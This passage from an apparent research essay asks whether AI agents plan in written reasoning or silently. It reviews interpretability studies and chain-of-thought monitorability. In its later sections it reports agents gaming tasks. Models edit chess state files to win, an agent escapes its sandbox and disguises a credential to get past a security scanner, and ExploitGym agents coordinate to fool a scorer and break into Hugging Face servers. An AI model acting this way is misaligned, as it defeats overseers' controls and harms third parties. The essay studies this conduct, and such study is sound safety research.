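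They also added a sentence asserting that the second most likely move was correct, and compared this with editing the activations directly:

| Change | Share of cases that switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Added sentence, eventual move below 70% probability | 100% |
| Added sentence, 70–85% | 92.5% |
| Added sentence, 85–95% | 90% |
| Added sentence, 95% or more | 62.5% |
| Activations pushed in a direction linked to the move | 3.6% |
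| Activations pushed equally far in a random direction | 3.6% |
| All activations for the last 12 reasoning tokens replaced | 20.8% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. But the model may have followed the sentence that names an answer as it would follow any suggestion. The transplants are better evidence that ordinary reasoning steers the action, at least for this small model in this grid. The failed activation edits show only that those particular edits didn't work.

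It's less clear that the model was using the information it had about its surroundings to compare its options. The researchers asked it about those surroundings at various points, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

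### Whether the words need their usual meaning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that people shouldn't read a chain of thought as thinking. They argue that when a model writes "aha", the only difference on its next run is one more token in its input, whereas a person who says "aha" may have just realized something. They think the resemblance to human reasoning may be accidental and that it encourages misplaced trust. In one of their studies, people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

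Their main evidence comes from transformers they trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and the resulting path. Because every step of A* has an exact meaning, the researchers could check whether the records the trained model wrote were valid. The validity of the records was only loosely correlated with the correctness of the paths. They then trained models on examples in which the record came from a different maze. These models found paths about as well as before, and sometimes better, while training on a mixture of correct and swapped records reduced accuracy. Reinforcement learning improved the solutions further without making the records valid.

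Llama and Qwen models trained to answer questions showed a similar result. Training on wrong intermediate steps followed by right answers worked better than training on correct steps.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that intermediate tokens may act as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text E for which

P(model solves T given T + E) > P(model solves T given T alone)

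This inequality can hold even if E makes no sense to a person. If they are right, training could replace readable language entirely with whatever tokens work best.

One reply is that text can affect behavior without explaining it in human terms, a distinction that Macar and colleagues also draw. A sentence only has to introduce or reject an option to count as part of a search, and the resampling experiments suggest that some sentences do. The objection from Kambhampati and colleagues is compatible with this, because it concerns what users can learn from the text. They explicitly exempt research on how the tokens help the model, citing *Thought Anchors* as an example, as well as tool calls, which have a definite meaning outside the model.

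The experiments also answer different questions. Swapping records in the training data shows that a model can learn to solve mazes without meaningful intermediate steps, but some existing models do depend on the content of what they write, as shown by changing numbers or transplanting reasoning at run time. Large reasoning models, unlike the maze models, also start from human language, so their words are more likely to have their ordinary meanings. This part of the objection still matters for anyone who reads an agent's list of options to find out what it considered, because a sentence can influence the action in a way the reader misunderstands.

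### Which tasks depend on the text

The case that the text carries the computation is strongest for hard problems with many dependent steps. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished reasoning by using probes, by making the model answer early, and by having another model judge from the text alone. On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods usually identified the answer well before it appeared in the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at more similar rates. For R1, the difference between the probes' rate of improvement and the text reader's was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

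Backtracking appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed large shifts, so it usually reflected real uncertainty. Scalena and colleagues found that the amount of idle text depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

The evidence that written reasoning rationalizes a decision already made is strongest for short yes-or-no decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small models would call a tool. A probe of each model's activations could usually predict the decision before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC above 0.9 in every test (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers then pushed the activations toward or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11–79% of the decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified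 the new choice. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only tool was a volume control. The model normally declined, but under the push it set the volume to 100 and wrote reasons for doing so.

Even this evidence doesn't rule out a role for the text. The researchers kept up the push while the model was writing, so it could have worked partly by changing what the model wrote. For Qwen3-4B, the one model they could also test without reasoning, the strongest push reversed 26–62% of decisions with reasoning and 18–29% without it. If the text had no effect on the decision, reasoning shouldn't have made the push more effective.

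Decisions about whether to refuse a harmful request also tend to settle early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that in four open models, the first 20% of the reasoning nearly fixed the outcome, and most later segments didn't affect it. Some requests are so clear-cut that they need little deliberation.

Models don't always make short choices early, however. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. With reasoning switched off, a probe predicted the decision from the prompt almost perfectly (0.997). With reasoning on, the probe scored only 0.664 before the reasoning began, barely better than a prediction from the prompt alone. Its score rose to 0.976 by the end, mostly late in the reasoning.

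The evidence best supports the view that the written reasoning partly shapes choices that call for judgment, such as assessing a candidate, weighing a hint or picking an agent's next move. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds some indirect evidence. In almost every setting, a model that read the chain of thought predicted properties of an agent's behavior much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally made prediction easier. This doesn't show that the reasoning caused the behavior, because text that merely accompanied a decision could also help predict it.

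The locked file probably involves more than one of these cases. Deciding whether to try a permission-changing command resembles deciding whether to call a tool, and the network may already favor one option before it writes anything. A written remark about the colleague could more easily change the choice between that command and a message to the owner. If the agent has to work out a long sequence of commands, each depending on the result of the last, it will have to rely on what it has written.

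## Search that happens without written words

An agent may respond to an error message by running a permission-changing command without writing anything first. Calling this a policy, π(a|s), describes only the input and the output. In between, the network might reproduce what programmers usually do after such a message, or it might represent several commands, estimate where each would lead and select one. Millidge expected the second to be hard with a fixed number of layers and no loops. Researchers have since looked inside several networks to check whether it happens.

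### Telling search from recall

Good performance doesn't show whether a network searches internally. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer that plays chess at close to grandmaster level without a program around it to explore future moves. The network may have learned to recognize patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, which is often a good move whatever else is on the board. Or it may work out what will happen next.

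To tell search from pattern matching, researchers start with problems on which familiar patterns tend to give the wrong answer. They train a probe to read a future action from the network's activations. They also train a similar probe on an untrained network or on the raw input, to check whether the probe is calculating the action itself. Since a network may hold information it never uses, they also alter that information and check whether the action changes as predicted.

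Looking ahead is only part of searching. A network looks ahead if it represents a later move and uses that representation to choose its current move. It could do this while considering only one line of play, whereas generate-and-evaluate planning also requires comparing alternatives.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, ran tests of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. Leela normally uses Monte Carlo tree search, but the researchers removed the search and kept the policy network, a 15-layer transformer that reads one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single run. The network learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier model, so it is a clear case of an amortized policy.

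The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller version of Leela did not, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it. Giving up the knight makes sense only because White can then checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

Leela processes each square of the board much as a language model processes a token, so the researchers could examine what it stored for h4 in particular. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for instance with one piece added or removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network, since a shallow pattern would probably have affected both. Then they ran Leela on the original position while copying in the activations for one square from the altered position.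 They measured the effect on the log odds of the right first move, where p is the move's probability:

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

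They also found one way the later move influences the earlier one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions, and one head in layer 12 often carried it from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads followed the way particular pieces move. In one puzzle, the researchers stopped the rook heads from using h4, so that the network couldn't compute what a rook there would attack. This change and its equivalents in other puzzles lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

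Finally, a probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela. A transformer with no loop had evidently learned to look ahead, at least in hard puzzles that it solved. But the puzzles were unusual in that the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

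Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) did, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead (counting both players' moves), but how it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

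A network can also look ahead and then choose its move on some other basis. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the mechanism had failed there or had worked but been overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. In such cases, the two seem to compete inside the same network.

Jenner and colleagues point out that the network in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead or search internally, though they didn't examine it. The title is accurate in that the system has no search program, but it doesn't establish how the network chooses its moves.

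### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most complete evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box in a corner is stuck for good, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. But its network had a loop, which ran three rounds of computation before every move.

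Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would next push a box off it and in which direction. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained only on the board. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, so the researchers could see plans as they formed.

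The agent built routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, it first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans became steadily more accurate.

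To test whether the plans controlled the moves, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited the agent's activations to represent "never" on the short route's squares and a move toward the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using randomly initialized probes. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long route.

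| Layer edited | Agent's own path: plan edit | Agent's own path: random edit | Path of a box: plan edit | Path of a box: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot between probes, but the plan edits clearly did better. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples of plans that improved. Still, the agent has something close to all the parts of generate-and-evaluate planning without writing any text. It learned them from reward, and reasoning models learn to deliberate in writing the same way.

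Sokoban suits this kind of study because each location in the agent's activations matches a square of the board, so researchers know where to look for a plan, but nobody knows where in a model's activations to look for a plan to change a file on a server. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, a standard network without a loop. They leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

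Leela and the Sokoban agent also suggest that internal search can fit into so few rounds of computation because the network can develop many options in parallel. Its fixed number of layers still limits how many steps can depend on one another. A chain of thought, by contrast, can continue for thousands of steps but considers options one at a time.

### A planned rhyme

The reason to plan is less obvious in next-token prediction than in a game. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained features (patterns that stand for a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it". It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

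When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. So the model had selected the line's ending before writing the words that led to it, and it had more than one ending available.

This is good evidence that the model has options and a plan that shapes what follows. It is weaker evidence of evaluation, because the model may have selected "rabbit" because the word is associated with carrots, without comparing the lines that each ending would allow.

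### Watching a looped model settle on an answer

Some language models have designs that let them compute for longer without writing. Such a model does its reasoning in its activations, which researchers call latent reasoning. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. It has two layers that take in the text, four that it runs over and over, and two that turn the result into a prediction. If P, R and C stand for these groups of layers and x for the question, then

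h_0 = P(x)

h_i = R(h_(i−1))

p_i = softmax(C(h_i))

Here h_i is the model's internal state after i loops, and p_i gives the probability of each possible next token if the model stopped there (softmax turns scores into probabilities). Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so the final layers learned to turn the state into a prediction after any number of loops. This let Cui and Ye see the model's current answer at every loop without training a probe.

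Researchers gave the model 260 questions with four possible answers each, let it run for 30 loops, and repeated every question 25 times with the answers in random order. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model first gave the four answers roughly equal probabilities, then moved to "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm", the right answer.

The model typically began with an exploration phase, in which it spread probability across the options. One option then became the most probable, usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. From there, the model either became more confident in this option or backtracked to another.

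Cui and Ye counted exploration as over once the probabilities had almost stopped changing for three loops in a row. To test whether its length depended on difficulty, they replaced the plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones. Questions with plausible wrong answers took 54% more loops, so exploration was about 35% shorter with the unrelated ones, not 54% shorter as the abstract says. When they removed the right answer, the model never settled on an option.

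A run counted as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops and a different answer later led for at least three and became the final answer. Backtracking occurred in 32% of runs with plausible distractors, and those runs were 34% more accurate than the others. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong answer most similar to the question, and in 52% it ended on the correct answer.

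The accuracy gain doesn't show that backtracking caused the improvement, because it compares different runs, and the questions that led to a switch may differ from the rest. The abandoned answer was the most similar distractor in 72% of cases, the second most similar in 22% and the least similar in 6%, so every abandoned answer was wrong. Either the model never switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which would be remarkable, or the count leaves those cases out. Omitting them would make backtracking look more useful than it was.

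It's also debatable whether this is search. The questions supplied the options, so the model didn't have to generate any. It also needn't have compared them. If its calculation started from loose word associations and improved with each loop, it would still spread its probability across the options, pick the tempting answer and then correct itself. Bush and colleagues could edit a plan and watch the agent follow the new one, but Cui and Ye only read the answers as they changed. Huginn is much smaller than current leading models, and Cui and Ye note that nobody has tested whether larger models or open-ended tasks show the same phases.

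### Recurrent depth and OpenAI's Astra

Running the same layers repeatedly, as Huginn does, is called recurrent depth, and a model built this way is a looped transformer. With 30 loops, each token passes through 2 + 30 × 4 + 2 = 124 layers, although the model has only 8 distinct layers. More loops allow longer reasoning between written tokens, which removes the limit that Millidge relied on. Companies also have a commercial reason to use looped models. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, cites studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computation.

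At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its soon-to-be-released GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. The chief scientist said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which allows only a little looping. If a model had the same number of layers as GPT-4 and ran a quarter of them five times, its depth would be 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2 times GPT-4's. In its statements, OpenAI doesn't specify which layers repeat or how often. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes another OpenAI researcher who rejects the claim that it reasons in "neuralese", a nickname for thinking in activations instead of language.

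People disagree about how much the loops matter. OpenAI attributes Astra's greater ability to work without writing to its general gain in intelligence. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, takes a similar view in an essay that 华尔街见闻 published in Chinese as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*. He argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and so backtrack less, and he finds no evidence that looping is responsible. The LessWrong post argues instead that the change is too large to fit the earlier trend, so something else must have contributed, and that recurrent depth is one possible cause.

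Unwritten reasoning has improved quickly. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on a December report by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, found that models are better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their base models predict text better, and that some changes in architecture also help.

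A network that solves a problem silently isn't necessarily searching, since better training may let it recall more or calculate more efficiently. But the game-playing networks show that training can produce internal search when search helps, and comparing a few shell commands is a much smaller task than a 40-minute mathematics problem. Cui and Ye suggest that an unfaithful chain of thought may be an incomplete account of an internal search. Their experiments can't test this, because Huginn wrote no chain of thought. In models that do write one, it can't be only an account of internal search, since transplanted reasoning changed which way the grid agent moved.

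Generate-and-evaluate planning may therefore continue inside the network without being written out. A future agent that finds the locked file might message the owner at once, without writing any reasoning first. It could have used a single run of the network to weigh messaging the owner against changing the permissions, or it could have learned to message the owner when a file is locked. The transcript would be the same in both cases. If a plan depends on what the server returns at each step, the transcript would still show the commands and results, but it might no longer include the reasons for choosing each command.

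## Agents that weigh ways around an obstacle

Researchers designed most of the choices examined so far, such as the maze with a useless key. Since 2024, AI developers and outside investigators have also published records of agents that hit obstacles like the locked file during a task. Some records include the chain of thought, so they show which ways around the obstacle came up, what the agent wrote about each and what it did next. The records don't prove that the written reasons caused the action, because nobody reran these agents with different reasons.

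### Two early cases

Before releasing o1 in September 2024, OpenAI tested it on cybersecurity exercises. In one, o1 had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves the break-in worked. By accident, the target wasn't running. According to ZME Science, o1 scanned the network to find the problem and came across a misconfigured service that controlled the machines in the exercise. It used the service to find the broken target and tried to work out what was wrong with it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the target that displayed the flag.

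o1 first tried a repair, which would have kept the exercise intact, and then took the shortcut. It may have preferred the intended route, or it may just have found the shortcut later. People at OpenAI were pleased with the result. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test* quotes a release-day post that counts the episode among o1's best moments.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, recorded more of the reasoning in early 2025. It asked models to play Black and win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them to beat by playing well. The models entered their moves through a command line (Fortune, 2025), which also let them reach the game's files. Palisade gave them a scratchpad for their reasoning (Popular Science, *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing*).

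In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that it needed to completely change its approach. It then reread the task and noted that the aim was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", according to Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*. It altered the file that stored the position to give itself a dominant one, and Stockfish resigned. In other games, models queried Stockfish itself for moves or overwrote the program that ran the game.

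o1-preview hadn't found a better chess move. It had changed its evaluator by deciding that fairness didn't count, and after that, editing the file was clearly the best option it had.

Palisade ran hundreds of games with each model. o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of them and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. According to a TIME report in the AI Incident Database, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older models without reasoning training, tried to cheat only when the researchers prompted them to. But the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview didn't cheat without hints either, so the experiment didn't cleanly separate reasoning models from the rest. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives firmer evidence that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models much more likely to exploit flaws in a task, and that more reasoning effort raises the rate further.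 It leaves open whether models learn particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

### Continuing where earlier models stopped

In the chess games, the models had only two broad choices, to play on or to cheat. An agent at work can usually also stop and report the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that seldom did so. OpenAI built it to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox (an isolated computer that restricts what an agent can reach), they gave up and reported back. The new model often persisted, including by searching for ways out of the sandbox.

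One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. Because the sandbox blocked outside sites, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its result. Earlier models had given up on this step.

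OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. The model had done well by the contest's standards, but it ranked two conflicting instructions wrongly. It treated the contest's rules as part of the goal, and the user's instruction and the sandbox as obstacles.

In another case, the model had to solve a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. It tried to get those solutions from the system that ran the evaluation, but a security scanner recognized a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model disguised the credential and tried again, and it wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A planner that takes the scanner for a technical fault would do the same. OpenAI points out that a sequence like this can be unacceptable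 as a whole even if each step looks acceptable.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. In one minor case, stuck processes had frozen the model's command line, and the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it did anything.

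OpenAI chose these examples and does not report how often such cases occur, but they fit the earlier point that a long run gives unlikely options more chances to come up.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has collected cases from several companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. They come from three kinds of source:

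| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Public documents: 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post | 24 |
| Companies that shared an incident anonymously | 2 |

METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. An AI agent searched the public documents, and METR included every incident described in enough detail. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Each incident has a score for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and one for deception. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and acted deceptively. In 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, but it never effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

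The catalogue can't show how common such behavior is. Nearly half of the incidents come from Anthropic, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail. METR began the collection for a study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw silently and redact its own nonpublic information. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents.

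The incidents are better evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. A planner that scores its options mainly by whether the task will pass behaves this way.

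### A test with impossible tasks

The fullest record of agents weighing workarounds comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study the transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day that OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

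On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to retrieve a flag from a target program by using one specified flaw in it. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another.

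The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded after some hours that its flaw couldn't reveal the flag, because the rest of the program never used the output that the flaw affected. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to install software, and that it could leave short notes there, so it posted a request for ideas. Other agents replied, and the service became a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

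Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to compute the right flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted it and stopped, but some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. So they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer.

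They were wrong about this, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. The later effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, couldn't have improved any score. A tree search given the wrong rules of the game would fail in the same way, by planning carefully around a move its opponent can't make.

### What the transcripts can show

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the original chains of thought. OpenAI had selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the message board, so agents that gave up early or never found the board are mostly missing. Any proportion calculated from these transcripts therefore applies only to agents that had already strayed somewhat from their task.

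AI agents did most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These readers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes that the investigators noticed only later, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators checked what they could by hand but say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

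OpenAI also limited how much of the original reasoning the investigators could publish, so many of the published quotations are paraphrases, and the investigators marked parts of some as uncertain. At least 96 transcripts contain tool results that the agents had faked while practicing how to fool the scorer. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents seem not to have faked their chains of thought, where they often described their plans to cheat in plain words.

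About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI has since deactivated it, and the investigators couldn't run it, so nobody could test its reasoning by removing sentences, as researchers did in the blackmail scenario. The agents also lacked the instructions that OpenAI's products include. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding its usual product instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym.

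### Comparing ways to pass

An agent that investigators call PHASEONE[big] had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. It took over PHASEONE10841's notes and became the board's main coordinator. It had already seen its computed flag. Agents called this being "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to detect the flag's first appearance in the transcript. PHASEONE[big] therefore needed a plan that would make a later success look genuine and hide that it had already seen the flag.

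Wijk and colleagues sort the many approaches PHASEONE[big] considered into three groups. The agents could replace the target with a version that the specified flaw could break, tamper with the records of their own actions, or tamper with the grading. Faking future records, for example, might make an attempt look successful, but it wouldn't hide the flag's earlier appearance. PHASEONE[big] assigned agents to all three groups at once instead of choosing the approach that looked best, as a search program explores several branches before it has determined which is best.

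Some agents compared options with numbers. Agent 49903 had thought of learning about the scorer by leaving behind a small program that would report to the board after the agent submitted its answer. As its deadline approached, it considered a version that would also interfere with the scoring. It was more than 90% confident that its computed flag was right, and it put the risk that interfering would ruin its submission at over 10%. It wrote "Keep simple", then estimated that interfering would help in under 5% of cases and raised the risk to perhaps more than 20%. It dropped the plan and deleted its reporting program minutes before submitting.

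Suppose the interference rescues every case in which the flag is wrong but ruins a fixed share of all submissions. With the agent's first figures, the flag passes 90% of the time, with or without the interference. With its revised figures, the flag alone passes 95% of the time, and adding the interference lowers this to 80%. The revised figures clearly favor the flag alone, but the agent wrote down its preference before revising them, so it may have used them to justify its decision as much as to reach it. In its published reasoning, the agent considers only the risk to its own result and the chance that a strict judge would reject the trick, not whether interfering was allowed.

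Other agents put the group's gains ahead of their own. Many experiments could wreck the run of whichever agent tried them, so coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It wrote that this would help the team but "forfeits our chance". It then agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it was poisoned. Another volunteer, KAM1196A, tried to delay for two hours. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that the expected total favored the sacrifice. The investigators couldn't confirm whether it followed through.

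In these cases the agents compared real alternatives, and the comparison sometimes went against their first inclination. But their goal had changed from passing their own task to helping the agents on the board pass theirs.

The board also let an agent read about a rare workaround that another agent had found and tested, so it no longer had to think of one itself. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Agents also shared news of failures. When one agent tried to force its machine to restart and never reported back, others posted warnings not to repeat the experiment. A single chain of thought often fails to keep track of what has been tried, but here the agents kept an imperfect shared record.

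### Joining the attack

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them, 38148c, came across exposed Hugging Face credentials online that still worked, and shared them with the other agents on the board. Early on July 11, it found a way to read private files on the company's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the effort before this discovery, and the share quickly rose above 90% afterward.

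Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining around the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
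| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The investigators think the scorer mattered more to the agents, since they could already compute their flags and many were sure their tasks had no proper solution. The investigators told Forlini that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

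Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, thought that even records of failed attempts might contain something new, and added that it had a large budget and could help others. Its estimate of the benefit was vague, but it saw almost no downside because it considered only its own budget and not the harm to Hugging Face. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test's target programs. It recognized that this was unlikely, sent other agents to check, and seems to have lost interest when they found nothing.

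OpenAI reports that by July 13, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the coordinators had stopped running early on July 12, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

### Knowing it was out of scope

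The agents generally knew that OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, though they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

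Neither reason answers the objection. The task was impossible, which explains why the agent wanted another route, and others were taking part, which shows at most that the route was popular. A planner would need to weigh the objection against the expected gain. Here the agent stated the objection and then moved on to reasons for continuing.

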